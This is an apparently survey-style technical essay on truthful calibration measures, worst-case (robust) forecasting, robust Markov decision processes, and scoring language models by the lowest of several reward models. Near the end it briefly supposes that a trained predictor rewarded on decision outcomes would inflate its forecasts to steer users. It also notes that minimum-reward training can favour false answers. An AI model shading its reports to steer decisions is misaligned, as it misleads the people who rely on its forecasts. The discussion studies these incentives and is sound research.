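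Haghtalab and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for the general case. For any sequence of any length T, the honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the best possible one. The ratio between the two therefore can't grow with T, but a forecaster might still gain something by lying. The measure is also complete and sound, and a forecaster can keep it to the order of √T even against an adversary.

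### Why random subsets don't repair U-calibration

Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, applied the same random subsets to U-calibration error and found that the resulting measure still rewarded dishonesty, for two reasons unrelated to cancelling past errors.

A forecaster can reduce her worst-case regret by hedging. Suppose the chance of rain is 20% on each of the first 100 days and 80% on each of the next 100. Honest forecasts have regret of order √T, because if it rains on 23 of the first 100 days, a user with a cut-off at 21% would have done better with the base rate of about 50%. Suppose the forecaster says 40% and 60% instead. As long as it rains on fewer than 40 of the first 100 days, her 40% lies between the frequency of rain and the base rate, so no user regrets following it. She expects 20 wet days with a standard deviation of 4, so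 40 wet days would be five standard deviations above the mean. Her expected error shrinks exponentially with T. Using random subsets of the days doesn't prevent this, since the margin is just as wide in a random half of them.

Plainly biased forecasts can have zero U-calibration error. Qiao and Zhao give the example of a forecaster who says 0% on days that are certain to be dry and 75% on an equal number of days that are certain to be wet. Every user does at least as well with these forecasts as with the base rate of 50%, so the error is zero, although the forecasts imply a quarter fewer wet days than there are. Hedging is also a simpler way to win the game with the fair and two-headed coins. A forecaster who says 62.5% for all the fair flips and, truthfully, 100% for all the certain heads has no U-calibration error unless more than 62 of the 100 fair flips land heads.

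The other source of dishonesty is discontinuity. A tiny change in a forecast can move it across a user's cut-off and reverse their decision. Suppose a forecaster gives a 49.9% chance of rain before each of 100 wet days and 50.1% before each of 100 dry ones. She is within a tenth of a percentage point of a perfectly calibrated record, but a user with a cut-off at 50% is wrong every day.

Qiao and Zhao use this to build a sequence that penalizes honesty far more heavily. The first outcome has a probability of exactly 50%. The next probability rises slightly after every 1 and falls slightly after every 0, and each step is half the size of the one before. Because the steps halve, all later probabilities stay above any that produced a 1 and below any that produced a 0. By the end, there is a cut-off that lies above every probability that produced a 1 and below every probability that produced a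 0. A user with that cut-off who follows honest forecasts is therefore wrong in every round.

Over 200 rounds, this gives the honest forecaster a U-calibration error of at least about 100. All the probabilities are very close to 50%, so the sequence is almost indistinguishable from fair coin flips, and a dishonest forecaster who says 50% every round has an expected error below 23. Over T rounds, the honest forecaster's error grows in proportion to T, while the dishonest forecaster's grows only as √T. Random subsets make no difference here either, because the unlucky user is wrong in every subset.

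The same sequence yields an impossibility result. Qiao and Zhao consider three conditions:

- The measure is complete, and in particular gives an error of order √T to someone who forecasts T fair flips at 50%.
- It is decision-theoretic, meaning that it is never smaller than a fixed fraction of the U-calibration error, so a low value protects every user.
- It is truthful, at least to the extent of having no gap between an honest error of order T and a strategic one of order √T.

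No measure meets all three conditions. Completeness requires a low error for the forecaster who always says 50%, because the sequence is so close to fair flips. The second condition requires a high error for the honest forecaster, because one user of her forecasts has large regret. Subsampled smooth calibration error is complete and approximately truthful, so it can't protect every user.

### Step calibration with less precise probabilities

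The construction needs extreme precision, because by round 200 the probabilities have to move in steps about 2²⁰⁰ times smaller than the first one. Qiao and Zhao therefore ask what happens if each probability includes random noise that the forecaster sees before she reports. For example, she might receive side information that shifts her belief by an unpredictable amount. They require the noise to be spread out enough that no narrow range of probabilities is too likely. A uniform distribution over an interval of width c meets this condition.

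Noise alone doesn't rescue U-calibration error. In the example with 20% and 80% days, an honest forecaster whose probabilities vary a little around those values still pays on the order of T^(1/3), and saying 40% and 60% still costs almost nothing. So they also change the measure. Step calibration error is

the largest value over a of |Σ (xₜ − qₜ)|, summed over the rounds with qₜ ≤ a

For each level a, step calibration error takes all the days with forecasts at or below a and compares the number of wet days with the total those forecasts implied. It counts a bias in either direction. U-calibration error in effect compares the wet days with a user's cut-off, so forecasts can be biased towards the base rate without penalty. In the hedging example, the forecaster who says 40% implies 40 wet days in the first 100, but about 20 are wet, so the error is about 20. The honest forecaster's average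 error is below 8.

Step calibration error is always at least an eighth of the U-calibration error, so it still protects users. Combined with random subsets, it is also approximately truthful in the noisy setting. An honest forecaster's error is at most the best possible error times a factor of order √log(1/c), plus a term that grows only as a power of log(T/c). The factor rises slowly as the noise shrinks, and Qiao and Zhao show that it can't be improved for this measure. If the outcomes are independent of one another, an honest forecaster's error is within a constant factor of the best possible, even without noise. This result doesn't cover the sequence with shrinking steps, because each probability there depends on earlier outcomes.

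### Exact honesty when all the forecasts come first

Much of the trouble comes from forecasters seeing some outcomes before they make their next forecasts. In a batch setting, a forecaster reports probabilities for a whole set of independent cases, such as tumour scans, before learning any of the outcomes. She can't use later forecasts to cancel past errors, but familiar measures still reward lying. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that under all previously known calibration measures, replacing every forecast with their average never raises the error, whatever the outcomes. A doctor who distinguishes between patients can therefore score worse than one who gives every patient the same probability.

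Their alternative, published in August 2025, is averaged two-bin calibration error. A cut-off between 0 and 1 splits the cases into two bins, one with forecasts below it and one with forecasts at or above it. Each bin's error is the sum of its forecasts minus the sum of its outcomes, squared. The measure is the sum of the two squared errors, averaged over all possible cut-offs and divided by the square of the number of cases.

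This rewards honesty because of a basic fact about variance. The expected square in a bin is the squared bias of the forecasts in that bin plus the variance of the number of events. For independent cases, the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances, so the two bins together always contribute

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

however the forecaster divides the cases between them. She can change only the bias, and honesty sets that to zero in both bins. The usual binned errors divide by the size of each bin, so a forecaster can gain by moving cases into a larger one. Step calibration error also divides the forecasts at a cut-off, but it takes the worst cut-off after seeing the outcomes. Hartline and colleagues average over the cut-offs instead, and since honesty is optimal for each one, it is optimal for the average.

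Honest forecasting is sometimes tied for optimal with a dishonest strategy. Suppose two patients have risks of 20% and 80%. Before the final division, honest forecasts have an expected error of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Reporting 50% for both also gives 0.32, because it puts them in the same bin, where the two biases cancel. The tie disappears if the forecaster must choose a method before she knows which patients she will get. If each patient is equally likely to be a 20% or an 80% case, always saying 50% has an expected error of 0.5, compared with 0.32 for honesty. Hartline and colleagues prove strict truthfulness for random samples of this kind.

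In October 2025, *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to classifiers that choose among many labels. One version computes the squared binned error separately for each label and averages the results. Another follows the common practice of measuring only the classifier's confidence in its top label, but here the squared error alone would reward lying about which label is most likely. Suppose a classifier with 100 labels gives a picture a 50% chance of showing a cat and a 2% chance of showing a lamp. Honestly naming the cat has an expected squared error of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Naming the lamp with 2% confidence has an expected squared error of only 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.02, because the label is almost certainly wrong and the stated confidence reflects that. Lu and colleagues therefore add a penalty for wrong labels, which shrinks as the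 number of examples grows. For this single picture, it raises the expected totals to 0.75 for the cat and almost 1 for the lamp, so the honest answer scores better.

Lu and colleagues tested these measures on nine image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures with 100 labels. They saved copies of each classifier throughout training, adjusted each copy's confidence using 5,000 separate images, and compared calibration with accuracy on another 5,000. Under the standard confidence error, changing only the number of bins could reverse the relationship and make the more accurate copies look worse calibrated. Under both truthful measures, higher accuracy went with lower calibration error whatever the number of bins.

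The experiment tested whether rankings are stable, not whether training against such a measure makes a classifier honest. Part of the agreement with accuracy also follows from how the measures are constructed, because for a calibrated classifier the expected value of each truthful measure is an ordinary proper loss divided by the number of examples, and proper losses reward informative predictions. Lu and colleagues limit their ranking guarantees to classifiers that are close to calibrated, and they warn that language models may not be after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

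### How small the incentive to lie can be

In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful when the forecaster sees outcomes as she goes, even if the outcomes are independent. This limit is broader than Qiao and Zhao's because it doesn't require the measure to protect users, but it rules out only exact truthfulness.

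If the measure ignores the order of the rounds, the fair and two-headed coins are enough to show why. Suppose all 100 fair flips land tails, which has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An honest forecaster then finishes with 50% on 100 tails and 100% on 100 heads, which looks badly miscalibrated. If she keeps saying 50% for the certain heads, she finishes with 50% on 200 rounds, exactly half of them heads. Over long enough sequences, a complete and sound measure must give the second record a lower error. So a forecaster who lies only in this case has a lower expected error than one who is always honest. For measures that depend on the order, Gokul and colleagues change a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one round by round, and show that at some round a forecaster with the right history gains by lying.

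Such histories can be so rare that the gain hardly matters. Gokul and colleagues construct a complete and sound measure under which the honest forecaster's expected error exceeds the best possible one by a factor that approaches 1 almost exponentially fast. They start with smooth calibration error per round, subtract an allowance for ordinary bad luck and count anything below zero as zero. An honest forecaster rarely exceeds the allowance, so she has almost nothing to gain by cancelling bad flips. They then add the average quadratic penalty with a small weight, which gives her a reason to be honest in every round. With one choice of settings, the factor for long enough sequences is at most

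1 + exp(−√T/64)

The formula gives about 1.2 at 10,000 rounds and less than 1.000001 at a million. Qiao and Zhao's result implies that this measure can't also guarantee every user low regret.

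## Forecasts and policies judged on the worst plausible model of the world

So far the forecaster has had one belief and faced several scoring rules. She may instead face one scoring rule and have several models of the weather. If she can't tell which model is right, a designer may want a forecast that holds up under all of them, and ask for

the report q that maximizes min over p in Γ of Eₚ[S(q, x)]

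where Γ is the set of probabilities she finds plausible and Eₚ is the average score when the chance of rain is p. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, call this the robust Bayes criterion.

With several proper rules and one belief, honesty was safe for a pessimist because the honest report was best under every component objective. Here each model of the weather sets its own component objective, and under a proper rule the best report is that model's chance of rain, such as 60% under one model and 90% under another. The worst-case objective compromises between these reports, and the compromise need not match the forecaster's best guess.

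### A plausible range of 60% to 90%

Suppose the forecaster's best guess is an 80% chance of rain, but she finds anything from 60% to 90% plausible. The quadratic score penalizes any report above 50% more on a dry day than on a wet one, so such a report scores worst when the chance of rain is 60%, the lowest she finds plausible. In that case the best report is 60%, with an expected score of −0.24. Reports of 50% or less have a worst-case expected score of −0.25 or lower, so the robust report is 60%.

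| Report | Expected score if the chance is 60% | If it is 80% | If it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| 80% | −0.28 | −0.16 | −0.10 |

Reporting 60% worsens her expected score by 0.04 under her own best guess, but improves her worst-case score by 0.04. If someone asks her how likely rain is, 60% is a dishonest answer, even though the scoring rule that led her to it is strictly proper.

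The upper end of the range also has no effect on the answer, so a forecaster who considered only 60% to 65% plausible would report 60% too, as would one who was sure of 60%. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, prove that every continuous, strictly proper rule has a neutral forecast, at which the score is the same whether or not it rains, and that a pessimist reports the plausible probability closest to it. The neutral forecast is 50% for the quadratic score and 57.7% for another strictly proper rule they give. A pessimist with a range of 40% to 90% would therefore report 50% under the quadratic score and 57.7% under the other rule, although a forecaster with a single belief would report the same probability under both.

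### The robust report as the least predictable model

Grünwald and Dawid explain where the robust report comes from. Take a scoring rule written as a penalty, and let H(p) be the penalty that a forecaster expects if she knows the true probabilities p and reports them. H is high when even a well-informed forecaster does badly, so it measures how unpredictable the outcome is. (It is the function G from the convexity theorem with its sign reversed.) For the log score, whose penalty is −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability she gave to what happened, H is the Shannon entropy

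H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Grünwald and Dawid show that under the log score, if the set of models is closed and convex, the robust report is the member of the set with the highest entropy. Call it p\*. The argument has two halves:

1. No report can guarantee a penalty below H(p\*), because p\* might be the true model, and if it is, no report does better than p\* itself.
2. Reporting p\* never costs more than H(p\*) on average. If it cost more under some other model in the set, then mixing a little of that model into p\* would give a model with higher entropy, and p\* would not be the maximum.

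The same reasoning works for other scores under suitable conditions, with a different H for each. For the original Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all outcomes, H is 1 − Σ p(x)². For a yes-or-no event, both versions of H peak at 50% and fall away symmetrically, so the log and Brier scores lead to the same robust report for any range of probabilities. With three outcomes the reports can differ, even though both scores are strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster knows only that storms of a certain kind, graded 1, 2 or 3, have an average grade of 2.5. Her robust report for the three grades is 11.6%, 26.8% and 61.6% under the log score, and about 8.3%, 33.3% and 58.3% under the Brier score.

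Grünwald and Dawid say they are neither recommending nor criticizing the robust approach, and they warn that maximum-entropy reports can conflict with ordinary Bayesian updating. They also analyse a version that judges forecasters by how much their expected penalty exceeds that of a forecaster who knew the true model. In the rain example, that excess is (q − p)², and the report with the smallest worst case is 75%, the middle of the range. This is closer to the best guess of 80%, but only because the best guess is near the middle.

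### Dice, doors and an unknown messenger

Worst-case reports are not always gloomy. *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (Van Ommen, 2015) gives an example in which the worst case leads to a better answer than the textbook rule. Someone rolls a fair die and tells you, truthfully, either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. You hear the first message. Most people who have studied probability would give each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. But a 3 or a 4 fits both messages, and you don't know how the speaker chooses between them. If she tosses a coin, she will give the other message for half of the 3s and 4s, so the right probabilities are 1/3 each for 1 and 2 and 1/6 each for 3 and 4.

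Those are also the worst-case optimal probabilities under the log score, even if you know nothing about how she chooses. If you give the mirror-image answer for the other message, your penalty for a roll of 3 is log 6 whichever message she sends, so her way of choosing can't increase it. Van Ommen acknowledges that real messengers rarely try to be as uninformative as possible, but defends the approach because it guarantees a limit on the expected penalty without any assumption about them.

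The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host opens one of the others to reveal a goat. If the car is behind the contestant's door, the host can open either of the other two, and the contestant doesn't know which he prefers. Under both the log and Brier scores, the worst-case answer is the familiar 1/3 for the contestant's door and 2/3 for the other closed door. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), a related paper, describes a variation in which the two scores give different answers. One of the other doors is split into two half-doors, each with a 1/6 chance of hiding the car, and the host opens either both halves or the remaining whole door. Under the log score, the contestant gives her own door 1/3 in both cases. Under the Brier score, she gives it about 38% if the host opens the two halves and 28% if he opens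 the whole door.

The answer also depends on when the imagined adversary chooses. Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, distinguish an adversary who picks a model before the forecaster sees any evidence from one who picks it afterwards. In the ordinary Monty Hall problem, a contestant who fixes her forecasts in advance gives her own door a probability of 1/3. Her expected quadratic penalty for that door is then 0.22, whatever the host's habits in choosing which door to open. If she instead waits for a door to open and then considers every habit he might have, the probability for her own door could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Under the quadratic score she therefore says 1/2, which guarantees a penalty of 0.25. The scoring rule and the evidence are the same in both cases, but the later adversary makes her forecast less accurate.

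### Why no scoring rule elicits the range from a pessimist

A forecaster who has only a range, with no best guess, can report her belief honestly only by reporting the whole range. Economists describe such a person as having multiple priors, and often assume that she judges each option by its lowest expected payoff over them. A proper scoring rule would have to give each such forecaster a reason to announce her own range instead of any other. Chambers (2008), in *Proper scoring rules for general decision models*, proves that no such rule exists for a class of forecasters that includes those who judge options this way.

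For a yes-or-no event, a short argument shows why this is impossible. Every report amounts to a pair of payments, one if it rains and one if it stays dry. Compare two pessimists, one with a range of 60% to 90% and the other with 60% to 95%. Both judge a report that pays more for rain as if the chance of rain were 60%, so they value it equally. They judge a report that pays more for dry weather by the top of their range, and the second forecaster values it less. So if the first forecaster's best report pays more for rain, it is also the best report for the second, and the payments can't separate them. If it pays more for dry weather, the same problem arises between ranges of 60% to 90% and 50% to 90%. (A report that pays the same either way has both problems.)

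Chambers also considers a pessimist who faces an ordinary scoring rule that asks for a single probability. The pessimist always announces a member of her set, and the designer can make her announce any member by choosing the right rule. In the example with 60% to 90%, adding 0.6 points to the quadratic score on dry days moves the neutral forecast to 80%, so she reports 80%. Such a bonus leaves an ordinary forecaster's report unchanged, as it did with rule B earlier, but it changes a pessimist's. Her report still doesn't reveal her best guess, because she would report 80% under this rule even if her best guess were 70%.

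### Asking for the whole range and drawing the weights at random

Singh and colleagues found a way to reward honest ranges by involving the person who will use the forecast. They first prove another impossibility result. If a forecaster has no way to settle her doubts, she can say that one report beats another only if it does at least as well under every probability in her range. Any scoring rule under which the honest range always passes this test must give every report the same score.

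Next, Singh and colleagues let the user announce how she will turn the range into a decision, and pay the forecaster a share of the proceeds. If the user says she will take the midpoint, a forecaster with a range of 60% to 90% has no reason to lie, but would earn the same by reporting only 75%. They show that this kind of tie remains for every announced method that respects unanimity, including taking the worst case. A method respects unanimity if it ranks one action above another whenever the first is better under every probability in the range.

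The ties disappear if the user draws the method at random after receiving the report, and tells the forecaster only how the draw works. Suppose she picks a fraction w between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, uses the probability that lies that fraction of the way up the reported range, and pays the quadratic score. The forecaster applies the same w to her own range. Her expected loss from misreporting is the average squared gap between the two results:

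- If she reports 60% to 90%, the gap is always zero.
- If she reports 60% to 80%, the gap is 0.1w, and she loses 0.0033 on average.
- If she reports a bare 75%, the gap is zero only when w is 1/2, and she loses 0.0075 on average.

Only the honest range matches for every draw. The general result requires that every weighting can come up and that the user has a unique best action for each probability.

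This doesn't refute Chambers, because Singh and colleagues assume a different forecaster. Their forecaster uses the user's draw to resolve her own uncertainty. A pessimist might instead average her score over the draw and then evaluate that average at the worst probability in her range. Reporting 60% to 90% would give her a worst-case score of −0.27, compared with −0.24 for reporting only 60%, so she would still report 60%. The method therefore works only if forecasters are willing to adopt the user's way of resolving uncertainty.

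In *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, Schmidt (2019) recovers pessimists' range of probabilities from their bets. A participant divides a stake between "rain" and "no rain" at each of many different odds, and the experimenter pays out on one of these bets at random. Someone with a single probability puts everything on one side, except at the odds that make her indifferent. A pessimist divides her stake whenever the odds correspond to a probability inside her range, because dividing it protects her whether or not it rains. The odds at which she starts and stops dividing it mark the two ends of the range. This too needs an assumption about how she treats the random draw, namely that she considers each bet on its own and doesn't use one to hedge another.

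A record of past forecasts is not much help in checking probability ranges. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a set of ranges as calibrated if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. By this definition, a forecaster who says "0% to 100%" every day is always calibrated.

### Agents that plan for the worst transitions

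Reinforcement learning has its own version of the robust objective. A Markov decision process describes an agent moving between states. In each state it takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A robust Markov decision process, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines it, replaces the single table of transition probabilities with a set of tables, 𝒫. The agent looks for

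the policy π that maximizes min over P in 𝒫 of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the average is over what happens when the agent follows π in a world with transitions P.

Forecasting is a one-step case. The action is the report, the next state is rain or dry weather, and the reward is the score. If the probability of rain can be anywhere from 60% to 90%, the optimal robust policy under the quadratic score is to report 60%. Risk aversion is a separate reason for shading reports, and the agent need not be risk-averse here. It maximizes its average reward under whichever probability in the range makes that average lowest.

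*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that for general sets of plausible models, even calculating the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. Researchers therefore usually assume that the set is rectangular, which lets an adversary choose the worst transitions separately for each state, or for each state and action. Over several steps, these choices can combine into a table of transitions more extreme than any model the designer had in mind.

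An agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.08 or a bet that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and stays dry the day after. The chance of rain is the same on both days, and the range is again 60% to 90%. At the best guess of 80%, the bet is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the agent should take it. If one model has to cover both days, the worst is 90%, and the bet is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is still more than 0.08. A rectangular adversary can use 60% for the first day and 90% for the second. The bet is then worth 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the agent turns it down because of a combination that none of the plausible models allows. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, also covers non-rectangular sets, including one nicknamed "lightning does not strike twice".

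The agent's choices are misleading evidence of what it believes. Refusing the bet suggests a belief below 8%, when the agent's best guess is 16%. The direction of the error depends on what the agent stands to gain. With the same models and the same best guess, an agent that sells umbrellas plans for a 60% chance of rain, while one that organizes picnics plans for 90%. The values that a robust agent calculates for its options are distorted in the same way, because they are worst-case averages, not predictions of how well things will go.

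### Robust training and calibration

Machine-learning developers use similar objectives to make models reliable for every group of users or under corrupted inputs. In principle, these objectives can skew a model's forecasts just as they skew a forecaster's. Suppose the training data come from two regions that the model can't tell apart. It rains on 60% of days in the first and 90% in the second, and the second supplies two-thirds of the data. A model that minimizes the average quadratic penalty predicts an 80% chance of rain, which matches the overall frequency. A model that minimizes the larger of the two regions' average penalties predicts 60%, which is calibrated for the first region but too low overall.

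Recent studies give some support to the idea that a model can be robust without being well calibrated. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that adversarial training, which minimizes the worst loss over small changes to the input, does nothing explicit to keep a model calibrated under those changes. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) studied Mixup, which trains a classifier on blends of pairs of examples, and found that the settings that made the classifier most robust to corrupted images could make its calibration substantially worse. This is only indirect evidence for shading towards a worst-case model, because Mixup blends the labels as well as the images. The study does not establish whether other methods have the same trade-off.

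*Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) uses robust training to make a model's estimates of unknown quantities deliberately conservative. A scientist who would rather have an interval too wide than too narrow may want this, but should not read the result as the model's best estimate.

### Keeping the forecast honest and the decision cautious

The obvious reply is to train the predictor for expected accuracy, so that it outputs 80%, and leave caution to whoever acts on the forecast. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) takes a similar position in its title. Coverage is how often a model's set of candidate answers includes the right one. The paper compares adjusting those sets after training with training for the worst-off group from the start.

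Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, worked out what a cautious user should do. She receives forecasts with some guarantee of calibration, considers every pattern of outcomes consistent with that guarantee, and picks the policy with the best worst case. Her best policy is always to act as if some probability were correct. In general, that probability is the forecast shifted in the direction that makes her problem hardest. She still shades the forecast, but only when making her decision, and the original remains available to everyone else.

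How far she should tilt depends on what is guaranteed about the forecasts. If she knows only that they are right on average over all days, she should ignore each day's forecast and act on the overall average. If they are right on average within bins, she should act on the average of the bin. She should not tilt at all under decision calibration, which requires the forecasts to be right on average over the days on which they would lead her to take the same action. For example, over the days when the forecast would lead her to carry an umbrella, the share of rainy days must equal the average forecast chance of rain.

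This is much weaker than full calibration, but it is enough because the value of carrying an umbrella on her umbrella days depends only on how often it rains over those days as a group. An adversary can move the errors around within the group but can't change how often it rains across it, so following the forecasts earns exactly the value they predict. No other policy can guarantee more, because every forecast might be exactly right, in which case following them is optimal.

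Kiyani and colleagues tested how caution affects payoffs on two datasets, using neural networks trained to minimize squared error. In one, a bicycle-hire manager chooses among three levels of capacity, and in the other, an investor chooses among three levels of investment in housing. The table shows the average payoff from acting on the forecast as it stands and from acting on the tilted version. The last two columns use the outcomes that are worst for someone who acts on the forecasts as they stand.

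| Data | Ordinary test, face value | Ordinary test, cautious | Worst case, face value | Worst case, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle hire | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| California housing | 0.216 | 0.207 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

Cautious decisions did 2% to 4% worse in ordinary conditions and 5% to 7% better in the worst case. But this worst case was mild, because the calibration guarantee still held. If conditions change so much that the guarantee fails, the user no longer knows how cautious to be.

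The separation has other drawbacks. A user who receives only "80%" can't tell whether the plausible range is 60% to 90% or 79% to 81%, and a cautious decision needs that information. She must either ask for the range, with the difficulties already described, or rely on a calibration guarantee. Grünwald and Halpern also show that requiring calibration can worsen the worst-case outcome. They extend calibration to sets of probabilities and prove that the only update rules guaranteed to be calibrated are those that condition on some event containing the observation. In the Monty Hall problem, no such rule leads to the best worst-case decision.

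The forecaster must also have no stake in the decision. If she knows that the user subtracts 20 percentage points from every forecast, and she wants the user to act on 80%, she will report 100%. A trained predictor would learn to do the same if its training rewarded it for the results of the final decision, so its reward must not depend on those results, even if prediction and decision-making are handled by separate modules.

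Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose an AI design built around this condition in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train a predictor to approximate the probabilities that a Bayesian reasoner would reach, and never use the consequences of its deployed answers as a training signal. Any planning or acting would happen in separate code that people can audit and that the predictor's forecasts can block. They support the design with semi-formal arguments about accuracy and safety. A single Bayesian probability averages over the plausible models, so the planning code couldn't use it alone to work out how bad things might be. But the code could query the predictor for the chance of rain assuming a particular model is right, and get honest answers of 60% for one model and 90% for another. It could then apply as much caution as its designers chose.

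## Language models scored by the lowest of several reward models

Developers who train a language model against several reward models still need a single score for each answer, and one way to get it is to take the lowest. If Rᵢ(x, y) is the score that reward model i gives to answer y on prompt x, the language model trains on

R(x, y) = minᵢ Rᵢ(x, y)

Scoring each answer by its lowest reward is a pointwise minimum, since a different reward model can set the score for each answer. This is harsher than letting an adversary choose one reward model for all the answers. An honest answer still scores highest if every reward model ranks it first. If the reward models favour honesty only on average, a familiar falsehood can score above an unusual truth. Experiments so far have measured the quality or accuracy of answers, not their honesty. In those experiments, using the lowest score usually works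 better than using a single reward model, but results are mixed when it is compared with averaging several.

An answer's score matters only in comparison with the scores of other answers. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, restate a standard formula for the ideal result of training with a penalty on drift from the starting model. Under this formula, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities. An honest answer therefore becomes more common relative to a false one only if it scores higher. The same comparison applies in best-of-n sampling, where a system picks the highest-scoring of several drafts.

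### When every reward model ranks the honest answer first

Let h be the honest answer to a prompt, and suppose every reward model scores h at least as high as any other answer y. Let k be the reward model that gives h its lowest score. Then

minᵢ Rᵢ(y) ≤ Rₖ(y) ≤ Rₖ(h) = minᵢ Rᵢ(h)

so h also has the highest minimum. If every reward model ranks h strictly first, so does the minimum. This is the pessimistic forecaster's proof with scores in place of expected scores. It holds even if the reward models don't share a scale.

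The premise is hard to meet because it must hold for every reward model on every prompt. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models that were almost equally accurate but often disagreed about the best answer. Their largest reward models for summaries of Reddit posts matched about 71% of human choices between two summaries. When two of these models, built on separately pretrained language models, each picked the best of 64 candidate summaries, they chose the same one only 26% of the time. This shows how rarely reward models are unanimous, though they need not have disagreed about honesty, since many of the summaries may have been equally honest.

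When the reward models are not unanimous, the honest answer wins only if its lowest score is higher than the lowest score of every false answer. The method is attractive because a low score from one reward model can be enough to reject a false answer, but it can also be enough to reject an honest one.

### When the reward models favour honesty only on average

Suppose five reward models each score an answer by its true quality plus independent Gaussian noise. The lowest of the five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. This matters little if every answer has the same amount of noise, since all the lowest scores drop by the same amount on average. But reward models may disagree more about some answers than others.

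Consider an honest but unusual answer with a quality of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and a false but familiar one with a quality of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Each reward model favours the honest answer on average, by half a point. The lowest of five scores favours the false one:

| Score used | Honest, unusual answer | False, familiar answer | Chance that the honest answer scores higher |
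|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.0 | 0.5 | 69% |
| Mean of five | 1.0 | 0.5 | 86% |
| Lowest of five | −0.16 | 0.27 | 27% |

Averaging cancels noise, so the mean of five reward models is more reliable than a single one. Taking the minimum turns noise into a penalty, which here makes five reward models much worse than one. Adding more makes the problem worse. With two reward models, the honest answer is slightly ahead, at 0.44 to 0.39, but with ten it is behind, at −0.54 to 0.19.

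The forecaster who was paid according to the lowest score after the outcome had the same problem. The lowest of the five expected scores is 1.0 for the honest answer and 0.5 for the false one, so a designer who could average out the noise before taking the minimum would rank the honest answer higher.

It would take data to show whether real honest answers resemble this one. An answer that corrects a popular misconception, or admits that nobody knows, may differ from most answers in the preference data. But an answer can also be unusual because it exploits a flaw in the reward model, in which case it should score lower.

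The best evidence for marking down unusual answers comes from Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They used a single reward model and trained a small network to predict its internal features on typical answers. When the network predicted badly, they treated the answer as unusual and lowered its score. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with a 3-billion-parameter language model writing 512 answers to each problem. Picking the answer the reward model scored highest gave 71.5% accuracy, and adding the penalty raised this to 81.1%. Picking by typicality alone gave 80.3%. On a harder set of reasoning problems, the most typical answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the answer the reward model scored highest.

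In those tests, familiarity predicted the truth better than the reward model did. The tests are weak evidence about questions where the familiar answer is a misconception, and they didn't involve an ensemble.

*On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) reports a side effect closer to the one in the example. It used five models to write, rather than judge, sentences describing tables of data, and penalized wording on which the models disagreed. A small penalty reduced invented content, but a larger one made the system drop statements it was less sure of, whether or not they were correct.

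### Penalizing disagreement

A gentler alternative is to take the mean score and subtract a multiple of the variance among the reward models:

mean − λ × variance

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this alongside the minimum and found that λ = 0.5 worked best when choosing among drafts. In the example above, the honest answer's expected score is higher than the false one's at λ = 0.5 (0.60 to 0.48) but lower at λ = 1 (0.20 to 0.47).

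Unlike the minimum, this formula can rank a false answer above an honest one even when every reward model scores the honest one higher. Suppose two reward models score an honest answer 6 and 1, and both score a false answer 0.9. With λ = 0.5, the honest answer's penalized score is 3.5 − 0.5 × 6.25 = 0.375, below the false answer's 0.9. Raising the higher of the honest answer's two scores increases the penalty, so it can lower the penalized score.

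Hahami and colleagues show that the mean, the minimum and the disagreement penalty are all versions of one formula,

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where r is the score of a reward model picked at random from the ensemble. They derive it by imagining an adversary who can put more weight on the low scores for each answer but pays a cost for doing so. If the cost is very high, the formula gives the mean. If the adversary can reweight freely, it gives the minimum. The disagreement penalty is exact when scores follow a Gaussian distribution and λ = 1/(2β).

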